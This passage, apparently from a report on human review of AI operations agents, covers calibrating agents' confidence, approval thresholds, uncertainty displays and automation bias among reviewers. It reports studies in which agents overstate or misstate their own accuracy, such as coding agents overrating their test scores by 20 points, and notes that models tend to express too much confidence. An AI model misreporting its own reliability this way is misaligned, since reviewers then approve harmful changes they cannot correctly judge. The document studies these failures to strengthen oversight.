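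Later estimators use more of the agent's run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words throughout the run, not only at the end. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They tested three small open models on command-line, database and programming tasks. The better of their two methods had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for an estimate based on average word probabilities. These are among the best results for agents, but a team that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations.

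Another approach is to train the agent to predict whether it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a small model on text games and simulated shopping, and the AUROC of its predictions rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such predictions would help an operations team decide which kinds of incident to give to people, but would help less with judging whether a particular rollback is safe.

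### Counting past results

A team can also look up how often the agent has been right on similar incidents. This requires no access to the model, but "similar" is hard to define. Claude Code did much worse on unfamiliar faults in SREGym, so its record on familiar faults would have badly overstated its chances of getting the unfamiliar ones right.

The record also needs outcomes that don't depend on the agent's own account. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which uses fixed rules, not a language model, to find the causes of network faults in Microsoft's cloud. The team measured CoreSec's accuracy against official incident reports, but the engineers who wrote those reports could see CoreSec's answer first, which may have influenced them. In an early version, other services' health summaries repeated CoreSec's past conclusions, and CoreSec then treated them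 as new evidence. This hid unrelated failures for hours.

Nobody learns whether rejected proposals would have worked, which leaves another gap in the agent's record. If reviewers reject the proposals that look riskiest, the record of approved ones will make the agent look more reliable than it is. Testing some rejected proposals on a copy of the system would partly fill the gap.

Some systems avoid probabilities. ARGUS originally stated its own confidence, but the figure was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. Senja and colleagues replaced it with a label based on how many tool calls had succeeded and how many other sources, such as runbooks, had contributed. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance that the diagnosis is right. ARGUS named the right cause in all ten tests, so the tests can't show whether the label separates right diagnoses from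 wrong ones.

CoreSec abstains when its evidence is inadequate. Engineers mark some signals as essential, and if one is missing or out of date, the rules that depend on it give no answer. About 60% of abstentions come from missing data and 39% from conflicting signals. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, the rate of false accusations fell from 18–22% under the previous scoring system to below 1%. CoreSec now abstains in 1.5% of cases. An agent that handles arbitrary software would probably have to abstain more often, because CoreSec's network has a regular layout and a few common kinds of fault.

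### Correcting a record of 100 proposals

Suppose the online shop has recorded the agent's stated confidence and the outcome for 100 proposals.

| Stated chance of being right | Proposals | Right | Actual share right | Corrected chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |

The stated figures average 76%, but only 66 proposals were right. Each figure is 10 points too high, so the team can read "90%" as 80%, "70%" as 60% and "50%" as 40%. The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.200. AUROC stays at 0.68, because the proposals remain in the same order. An agent that always stated 66% would score 0.224, so the stated figures contain some information.

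These scores flatter the correction because they come from the same 100 proposals that produced it. The team should test it on later ones.

### When to approve

The corrected figures become useful once the team compares them with the costs of each error. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, and let L and D be the costs of a miss and a false rejection, as in the earlier formula for the value of a review. Approving the proposal loses p·L on average, and rejecting it loses (1 − p)·D. The reviewer should approve if

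p·L < (1 − p)·D

which rearranges to

p < D / (L + D)

With D at $5,000 and L at $95,000, the limit is 5%. All three groups are well above it, since even the most confident proposals are wrong 20% of the time. If the agent's stated 90% confidence were accurate, the 10% error rate would still exceed the limit.

A canary reduces L. If it caps the loss at $1,900, the limit rises to about 72% and all three groups qualify, including proposals that are wrong more often than right. A canary also delays the benefit of a sound change. If the delay costs $500 of the $5,000, the limit falls to about 70%.

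This result depends heavily on the canary detecting the harm. If it misses one harmful change in ten, and each missed change costs the full $95,000, the average loss rises to $11,210 and the limit drops to 31%. Only the proposals stated at 90% would then qualify.

The rule compares only approval and rejection, but a reviewer can also run a check first. Suppose a test passes for 95% of sound proposals and 10% of harmful ones. For a proposal with a 20% chance of being wrong, a pass lowers that chance to about 2.6%, below the 5% limit. A good test that takes half a minute can therefore make a proposal safe enough to approve, which correcting the agent's confidence could not do.

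### Sending low-confidence cases to people

A common design lets the agent act when its confidence is high and passes other cases to a person. This works only if the person does better than the agent on those cases. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) distinguishes finding errors from fixing them. In one experiment, a confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.990, but acting on it changed no outcomes and took 4.32 times as many model calls. The benefit of a second opinion is the share of cases it corrects, minus the share it changes from right to wrong, minus the resources it uses.

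*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy improved when people answered the questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. More than 420 people took part, and the questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 69.3% when people took the low-confidence questions. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. The possible gain was also small, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

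Xu and colleagues then looked at the questions on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of these right, and people without help got 28.4%. Other participants, who saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, got 38.3%. This help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.213).

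According to the published averages, replacing the model's answers with those of unaided people would have corrected the answers to about 12% of these questions but introduced errors in about 21%. With help, people would have corrected 15% and introduced errors in 15%. The confidence signal had found hard questions, but most of them were hard for people too.

The participants were members of the public, and an engineer who knows the shop's database might correct far more of an agent's errors. The results still suggest that low confidence alone is a poor reason to involve a person. An agent that is unsure because its data are old should read the data again, but it should ask a person if it is unsure whether the shop can tolerate slow checkouts for another ten minutes. A confidence threshold also doesn't catch errors the agent makes confidently. On the deception questions, every confidence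 measure had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level.

### Small samples and changing systems

The invented record of 100 proposals gives only rough estimates. The 50% group has 8 right out of 20, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%. The 90% group has 40 right out of 50, which gives a range of 67% to 89%, so its error rate is above the 5% limit. Even with no mistakes, the team would need 59 proposals to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%.

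Published comparisons have the same difficulty. Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex's early estimates, but with 100 tasks the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE depends on how researchers group the confidence figures, and that a different grouping can change which method looks best. A test also needs enough errors. One of Sethi's comparisons needed at least six changed outcomes to reach statistical significance, but the original answers contained only four errors, so even correcting all of them would not have been enough.

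A larger record helps only while the agent and the system stay the same. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents predicted their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. A team that had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates and kept doing so with Opus 5 would turn a 10-point underestimate into a 30-point one. The agents made their predictions at different stages in the two experiments, which may explain part of the reversal. If so, a change of prompt could also make an old correction wrong, and a team may change its prompts as often as its models.

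Changes to the shop's own systems can have the same effect. Successful rollbacks from before the schema change are weak evidence about rollbacks after it. The team should start a new count after any major change and use the old figures only as a rough guide. It can also watch for sudden drops in accuracy. Suppose proposals stated at 90% used to be right 80% of the time. If that rate hadn't changed, there would be only about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer of the next 20 would be right, so after a result that low the team should stop relying on the old correction until it finds out why. Before switching models, the team can have the new one diagnose past incidents from saved data. This gives an early estimate of how often its diagnoses are right, but not of whether its fixes would work.

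## Showing uncertainty to the reviewer

An estimate of how likely a proposal is to be wrong helps only if the reviewer understands it and makes better decisions with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, distinguish two ways a model's confidence can fail to reach its reader. The "calibration gap" is the difference between how closely the model's confidence and the reader's confidence in the model match the model's accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in one diagnosis and 95% in another, but writes both as plain statements. An engineer who is 90% sure of both will trust the weaker diagnosis too much and won't know which one to check.

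A team that wants to close these gaps has to choose how to show the uncertainty, in how much detail, and when. The experiments on these choices used medical questions, puzzles, income predictions, radar images and flight simulators, so they apply to operations agents only by analogy.

### Percentages and frequencies

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use an AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. These figures were well calibrated.

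Participants who saw the AI's confidence figures used its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the figures made little difference. Participants who did not see them relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Showing confidence therefore improved the match between participants' trust and the AI's reliability, but did not make the final predictions more accurate.

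Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two formats. Another likely advantage of frequencies is that they can show a reviewer the size of the record. "40 of the last 50" and "4 of the last 5" are both 80%, but an engineer has good reason to put more weight on the larger record.

A percentage can also be ambiguous. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the response was right, some the share of the response that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between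 meanings during their interview. An engineer could take "80%" on the checkout proposal to be the chance that the release caused the slowdown, the share of checks that passed, or the chance that the rollback is safe. The display should state which of these the percentage measures.

Interviewees also wanted to know how the AI had arrived at its figure, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' confidence in their decisions and self-reported reliance on the AI were about the same whether they saw an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. The AI's certainty itself had a small effect on participants' confidence, which averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not.

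*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier result in which people made more accurate final decisions when a model was presented as more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence can help when people ignore too much good advice, but it would probably also cause reviewers to miss more errors.

An agent can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers instead of giving a single number. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) describe these lists, called "prediction sets", in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works. The sets include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and the two cite evidence that they improve people's decisions. In the checkout case, a set might contain "the 14:00 release" and "a lock on the orders table", which gives the engineer two explanations to tell apart. But the chosen rate holds only while new incidents resemble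 the old ones.

### Verbal labels

A label such as "high confidence" is quicker to read than a number, but people interpret it differently. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Similar phrases also differed, with rates of 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance.

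Moghaddam and Alipour note that language models rarely hedge unless asked and tend to express too much confidence. A team that wants confidence labels should therefore derive them from corrected confidence figures, with a fixed range for each label, instead of letting the agent choose its own words.

Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels with other formats in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the screenshot had a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

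The effects were small. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages (d = 0.13, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen some expression of confidence, trust then fell by 1.42 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. The experiment measured participants' impressions of a single screenshot, not their decisions, but it gives a team little reason to spend weeks choosing between a label and a percentage.

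### Hedges

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt within a message. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but" on half.

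First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but those effects could be due to chance. People without AI had the highest share of correct answers, at 74.2%.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The gain must therefore have come from general caution, which helps when an AI is wrong half the time but could do harm with a better AI. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right, so a randomly placed hedge would increase overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. A reviewer might still want such hedges at a lower error rate if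 accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

First-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person wording strengthens whatever message it carries, so a first-person statement of confidence could increase over-trust.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested what happens when hedges do appear on the wrong answers. In recorded puzzle sessions, a person who could see a target pattern told an AI which of 24 pieces to place. Descriptions such as "the pink spiral piece" could fit more than one piece. 210 new participants viewed these sessions, read the AI's message about each move and decided whether to accept it. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

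| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped even without any mention of uncertainty, because people could compare the piece with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves, and to none of the right ones, helped further. The researchers needed the answer key to place these hedges, so no real system could place them the same way.

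The realistic version used the model's own uncertainty. The model hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% of all moves that were wrong. Hedges on right moves cut their acceptance rate from 87% to 49%. Suppose these acceptance rates applied to 80 sound proposals and 20 harmful ones. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges would prevent between one and two misses and hold up about 15 more sound proposals. The difference in misses could be chance, but hedges based on such a weak signal clearly aren't worth the delay to sound proposals.

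An operations team with better discrimination could do better than this, and one that bases its hedges on failed or missing checks might do better still. Either way, the team should measure how often hedged proposals are wrong before showing the hedges to anyone.

### One figure or marks on separate claims

Marking each claim separately seems better than giving a single figure, which doesn't show which claim is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini. The AI's answers were right for four questions and wrong for four. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

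The experiment assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed the answer without any indication of uncertainty. Another added a single percentage, drawn as a bar, for the whole answer. A "relation-level" display broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, connected them in a diagram and gave each a percentage. A "token-level" display shaded individual words red, using darker shades for words the model had assigned lower probability.

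| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One figure | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Marks on relations between claims | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Marks on words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

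Marks on words raised agreement with the AI both when it was right, from 82.7% to 88.6%, and when it was wrong, from 51.7% to 57.3%. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people. That could happen if most of an answer appears without shading. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. An agent could assign a high probability to every word of "the previous version works normally" and still be wrong about the database.

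When the marks were on the relations between claims instead, people agreed with the AI about as often as without any marks, but they opened fewer links and ran fewer searches. One person said they had not checked because the tool summarised "all key information". The display may have felt like a check, even though the model that produced the answer also produced every figure in it.

This result can be read more favourably, because people with the relation display were about as accurate as people with no uncertainty display while checking less. They also checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. If these findings held up in larger studies, the marks would save time. But a reviewer who stops looking at outside evidence depends entirely on the model's marks, and the model's confidence in this experiment was uncorrected and probably too high.

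None of the displays clearly improved accuracy. The experiment can't isolate the effect of level of detail, because each display also had its own visual design and method of estimating uncertainty. A red shade over a word might work differently from a percentage beside it. The experiment also compared many outcomes, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance.

For an operations agent, this is weak evidence against shading words and a reason for caution about confidence diagrams. It does not rule out marking a single claim that nobody has checked, since whether a claim was checked is a fact about the investigation and the model doesn't have to estimate anything.

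### Before or after the reviewer forms a view

A reviewer who sees "95% confident" first may read the evidence with that figure in mind. Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first would avoid this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Zhang and colleagues had participants answer each question alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and finally an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose over the stages, so the explanation left participants more confident but not more accurate.

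Participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their final answers were right only about half the time. People may be reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it, but the results can't confirm this because no group saw the AI's answer from the start. The published statistics also imply that there were only about 27 participants.

The display can hold back the confidence figure until the on-call engineer has read the proposed change and its preconditions. This adds almost no time, whereas asking the engineer for a full independent diagnosis would take much longer while customers wait. No experiment described here compared showing a confidence figure early with showing it late, so a team that cares about the order should test it.

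### All the time or only when uncertainty is high

The simplest display gives one fixed reliability figure, such as "this agent is right 66% of the time". McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared this with a continually updated display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a system that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the others received continual updates on its confidence.

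Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence that showing uncertainty can improve performance, because the participants were experienced and the study measured what happened to the aircraft. It supports giving each proposal its own uncertainty estimate instead of a general warning that the agent can make mistakes.

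A team could go further and show uncertainty only when it is high, which would keep routine proposals short. But reviewers might then take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Suppose the display warned about every proposal below 90% stated confidence in the online shop's record of 100 proposals. It would mark 50 proposals, including 24 of the 34 wrong ones, but the other ten wrong proposals would have no warning.

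The evidence is mixed on whether the absence of a hedge falsely reassures people. When Poelitz and colleagues based hedges on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than when there were no hedges at all (62% against 56%), although this difference could be due to chance. When they used the answer key to place hedges, people accepted the unhedged wrong moves less often (37% against 51%). Kim and colleagues found that the absence of a hedge did not make people worse at spotting wrong answers.

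The choice also depends on which error the team wants to reduce. In the income experiment, showing confidence increased reliance on the AI mainly when its confidence was high. A team that loses time to false rejections may want that effect and could show high confidence as well as low, provided the figures are accurate. A team that worries mainly about misses could show only low confidence.

### Why a good signal may not improve decisions

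Even an accurate uncertainty signal doesn't help if the reviewer knows no more than the AI. In the income experiment, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and participants were less accurate at every level of the AI's confidence. They mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident. When it was unsure, they had good reason to distrust it, but their own answers were even less likely to be right. Xu and colleagues found much the same when they passed low-confidence questions to members of the public.

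Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a fact that the AI lacked, the person's marital status. This did not help either, perhaps because one extra fact was too small an advantage. An engineer who knows the shop's database has a much larger advantage, but only on questions about that database. Given a warning about an unfamiliar network device, the same engineer might know no more than the agent.

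Reviewers may also use the signal in place of checking. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students looked for a hidden target in simulated radar images, with advice from a detection aid. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, students reported a target in 81% of the images that had none, compared with 57% when they had no aid. Some of this was reasonable, because three-quarters of the images given 75% confidence did contain a target. But Spain and Bliss think the behavior resembled automation bias, with students using the aid's confidence as a shortcut. Students also followed the aid more readily when it was described as an expert system, though only when the images were poor.

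Some reviewers understand the warning but can't act on it. The students saw each image for one second, and the aid's advice appeared after the image had disappeared, so a low-confidence warning could not prompt them to look again. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants could check as much as they liked, but the questions were hard for people without medical training. One participant reported verifying information carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the answers right, no better than guessing.

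The pilots in the icing study were in a much better position because they knew how to fly, could see how the aircraft responded, and could reverse a response that wasn't working. An engineer reviewing a rollback has similar advantages if they know the system, can run a test and can stop a canary. If the engineer is given a percentage but has no access to the database, their position is closer to that of a student whose radar image has already disappeared.

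### Two displays for the checkout proposal

Suppose the agent has no permission to read the orders database, because it contains customers' addresses. It can't test whether the old version of the checkout software works with the current orders table, so it has to ask the engineer. Its stated confidence is 90%, which the team's record corrects to 80%. A bare display would look like this:

> **Roll back checkout from 5.2 to 5.1**
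>
> Confidence: 80%

The engineer learns that the agent might be wrong, but not what it might be wrong about. Under the 5% approval limit from the last section, they should reject the proposal, which happens to be the right decision here. But the same rule would reject all 50 proposals in this group, blocking 40 sound ones to stop 10 harmful ones. If they decide that 80% is good enough, they approve all 50, including the 10 harmful ones.

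A more useful display would name the doubt and give the engineer a way to resolve it:

Suppose an agent proposes rolling back checkout from 5.2 to 5.1 on all 20 production servers. It tells the reviewer that it has not verified that 5.1 can save orders to the current orders table, and that the shop will stop recording orders if it can't. To settle this, the agent provides a query that lists the columns that the live table requires and 5.1 never fills. If the list contains any column, the reviewer should reject the rollback. The agent also reports that traces support its claim that the 14:00 release slowed checkout, and that 40 of the last 50 proposals with the same stated confidence were right.

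The engineer runs the query, which returns "delivery_slot", and rejects the rollback. If the release had not changed the table, the query would have returned an empty list and the engineer could have dismissed this doubt. The query therefore lets the engineer distinguish between proposals with the same percentage. It takes seconds and uses access that the engineer has and the agent lacks.

Experiments support parts of this display. In the puzzle study, a precise description of the AI's action reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% without reducing acceptance of right ones, which supports stating the exact change. Warnings also worked well when they appeared on the moves that were actually wrong. Warnings based on missing checks may mark wrong actions more accurately than warnings based on the model's own confidence, but nobody has measured this for operations agents. None of these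 studies tested whether reviewers decide better when a warning comes with a query that would settle it. The best argument for including the query is the more general finding that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

The display also avoids telling the engineer to approve. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested two kinds of icing display on 27 pilots. A status display described the icing condition, while a command display told the pilot what to do. Both helped when they were accurate, but when the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly with command displays. The study had only nine pilots in each group, but it suggests that an agent should present what is known and unknown before its recommendation.

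One risk of the longer display is that an engineer who sees one unverified item may assume nothing else needs checking, just as people with the relation-level diagram may have felt that the checking was done. The list should therefore come from the team's requirements, not from the agent, as with the preconditions in a review bundle. It is easy to measure from the database's logs whether engineers would run the query or approve as before.

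## Why reviewers approve harmful proposals, and what reduces it

A reviewer with a complete bundle and a clear warning can still approve a harmful proposal. Researchers sort these mistakes into commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) and omission errors (overlooking a problem because the automated system did not report it). Each type has several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

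### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed marked points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

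Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the right answer. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped whenever it was right.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. An operations team therefore can't rule out over-trust by asking its engineers whether they trust the agent.

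Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. They explained both by how people direct their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one and take most of a person's attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. It gives no pooled effect size, but a later meta-analysis of clinical software found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%.

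### Experts who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

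| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The drop is still very large for people doing their own job.

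Newer studies mostly find that experience helps people resist AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

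Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias. Their course covers AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that training caused the difference.

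For an operations team, the relevant experience is probably with the particular system.

### Anchoring on the agent's diagnosis

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with the "weight of advice":

Weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose the on-call engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that the 14:00 release caused the slowdown. The agent estimates 90%, and the engineer moves to 65%. The weight is (65 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the agent, and 1 means adopting its figure.

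Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. On average, people move only about 30% of the way. However, people also move toward advice that is wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, and its estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the much larger drop in the mammogram study, because it counts reversals of correct answers,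 while Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy with right and wrong suggestions.

In the checkout case, anchoring on the agent's diagnosis is risky even though the diagnosis is correct. The engineer may confirm that the release caused the slowdown, then carry that confidence over to the rollback. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found something similar among trainee doctors reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. An engineer therefore needs to judge the fix separately, even after confirming the cause.

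### Failing to look because nothing raised an alarm

People can look less carefully when an automated system flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology trade press report, describes a study in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those images less, and for less time.

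The missing evidence was in the picture, so more looking could have helped. In the checkout case, however, the new column appears only in a record that the agent never opened, so something other than the agent has to prompt the reviewer to look there.

Effort affects whether people check and correct proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when the correction took extra work. More engineers will probably open the column list if it is one click away than if they have to request access.

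### Habit and the prevalence effect

Most proposals from a good agent are sound, so reviewers get used to approving them. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, refusals declined over a session, which fits this pattern, though fatigue could also explain the decline.

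Visual search experiments show that people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

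Rarity seems to cause misses in more than one way. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they haven't found one. Some misses are slips, in which a person gets into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and responds too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

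It is partly rational for reviewers to demand more evidence of harm when harmful proposals are rare. Suppose a warning sign appears on 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of sound ones. If 20% of all proposals are harmful, two-thirds of those with the sign are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the figure falls to 7.5%. But with the costs used earlier, a reviewer should approve a proposal only when its probability of harm is below 5%, so the reviewer should still check or reject one with the sign. Ending the search early has no such justification when a thorough look takes little effort compared with the loss it could prevent.

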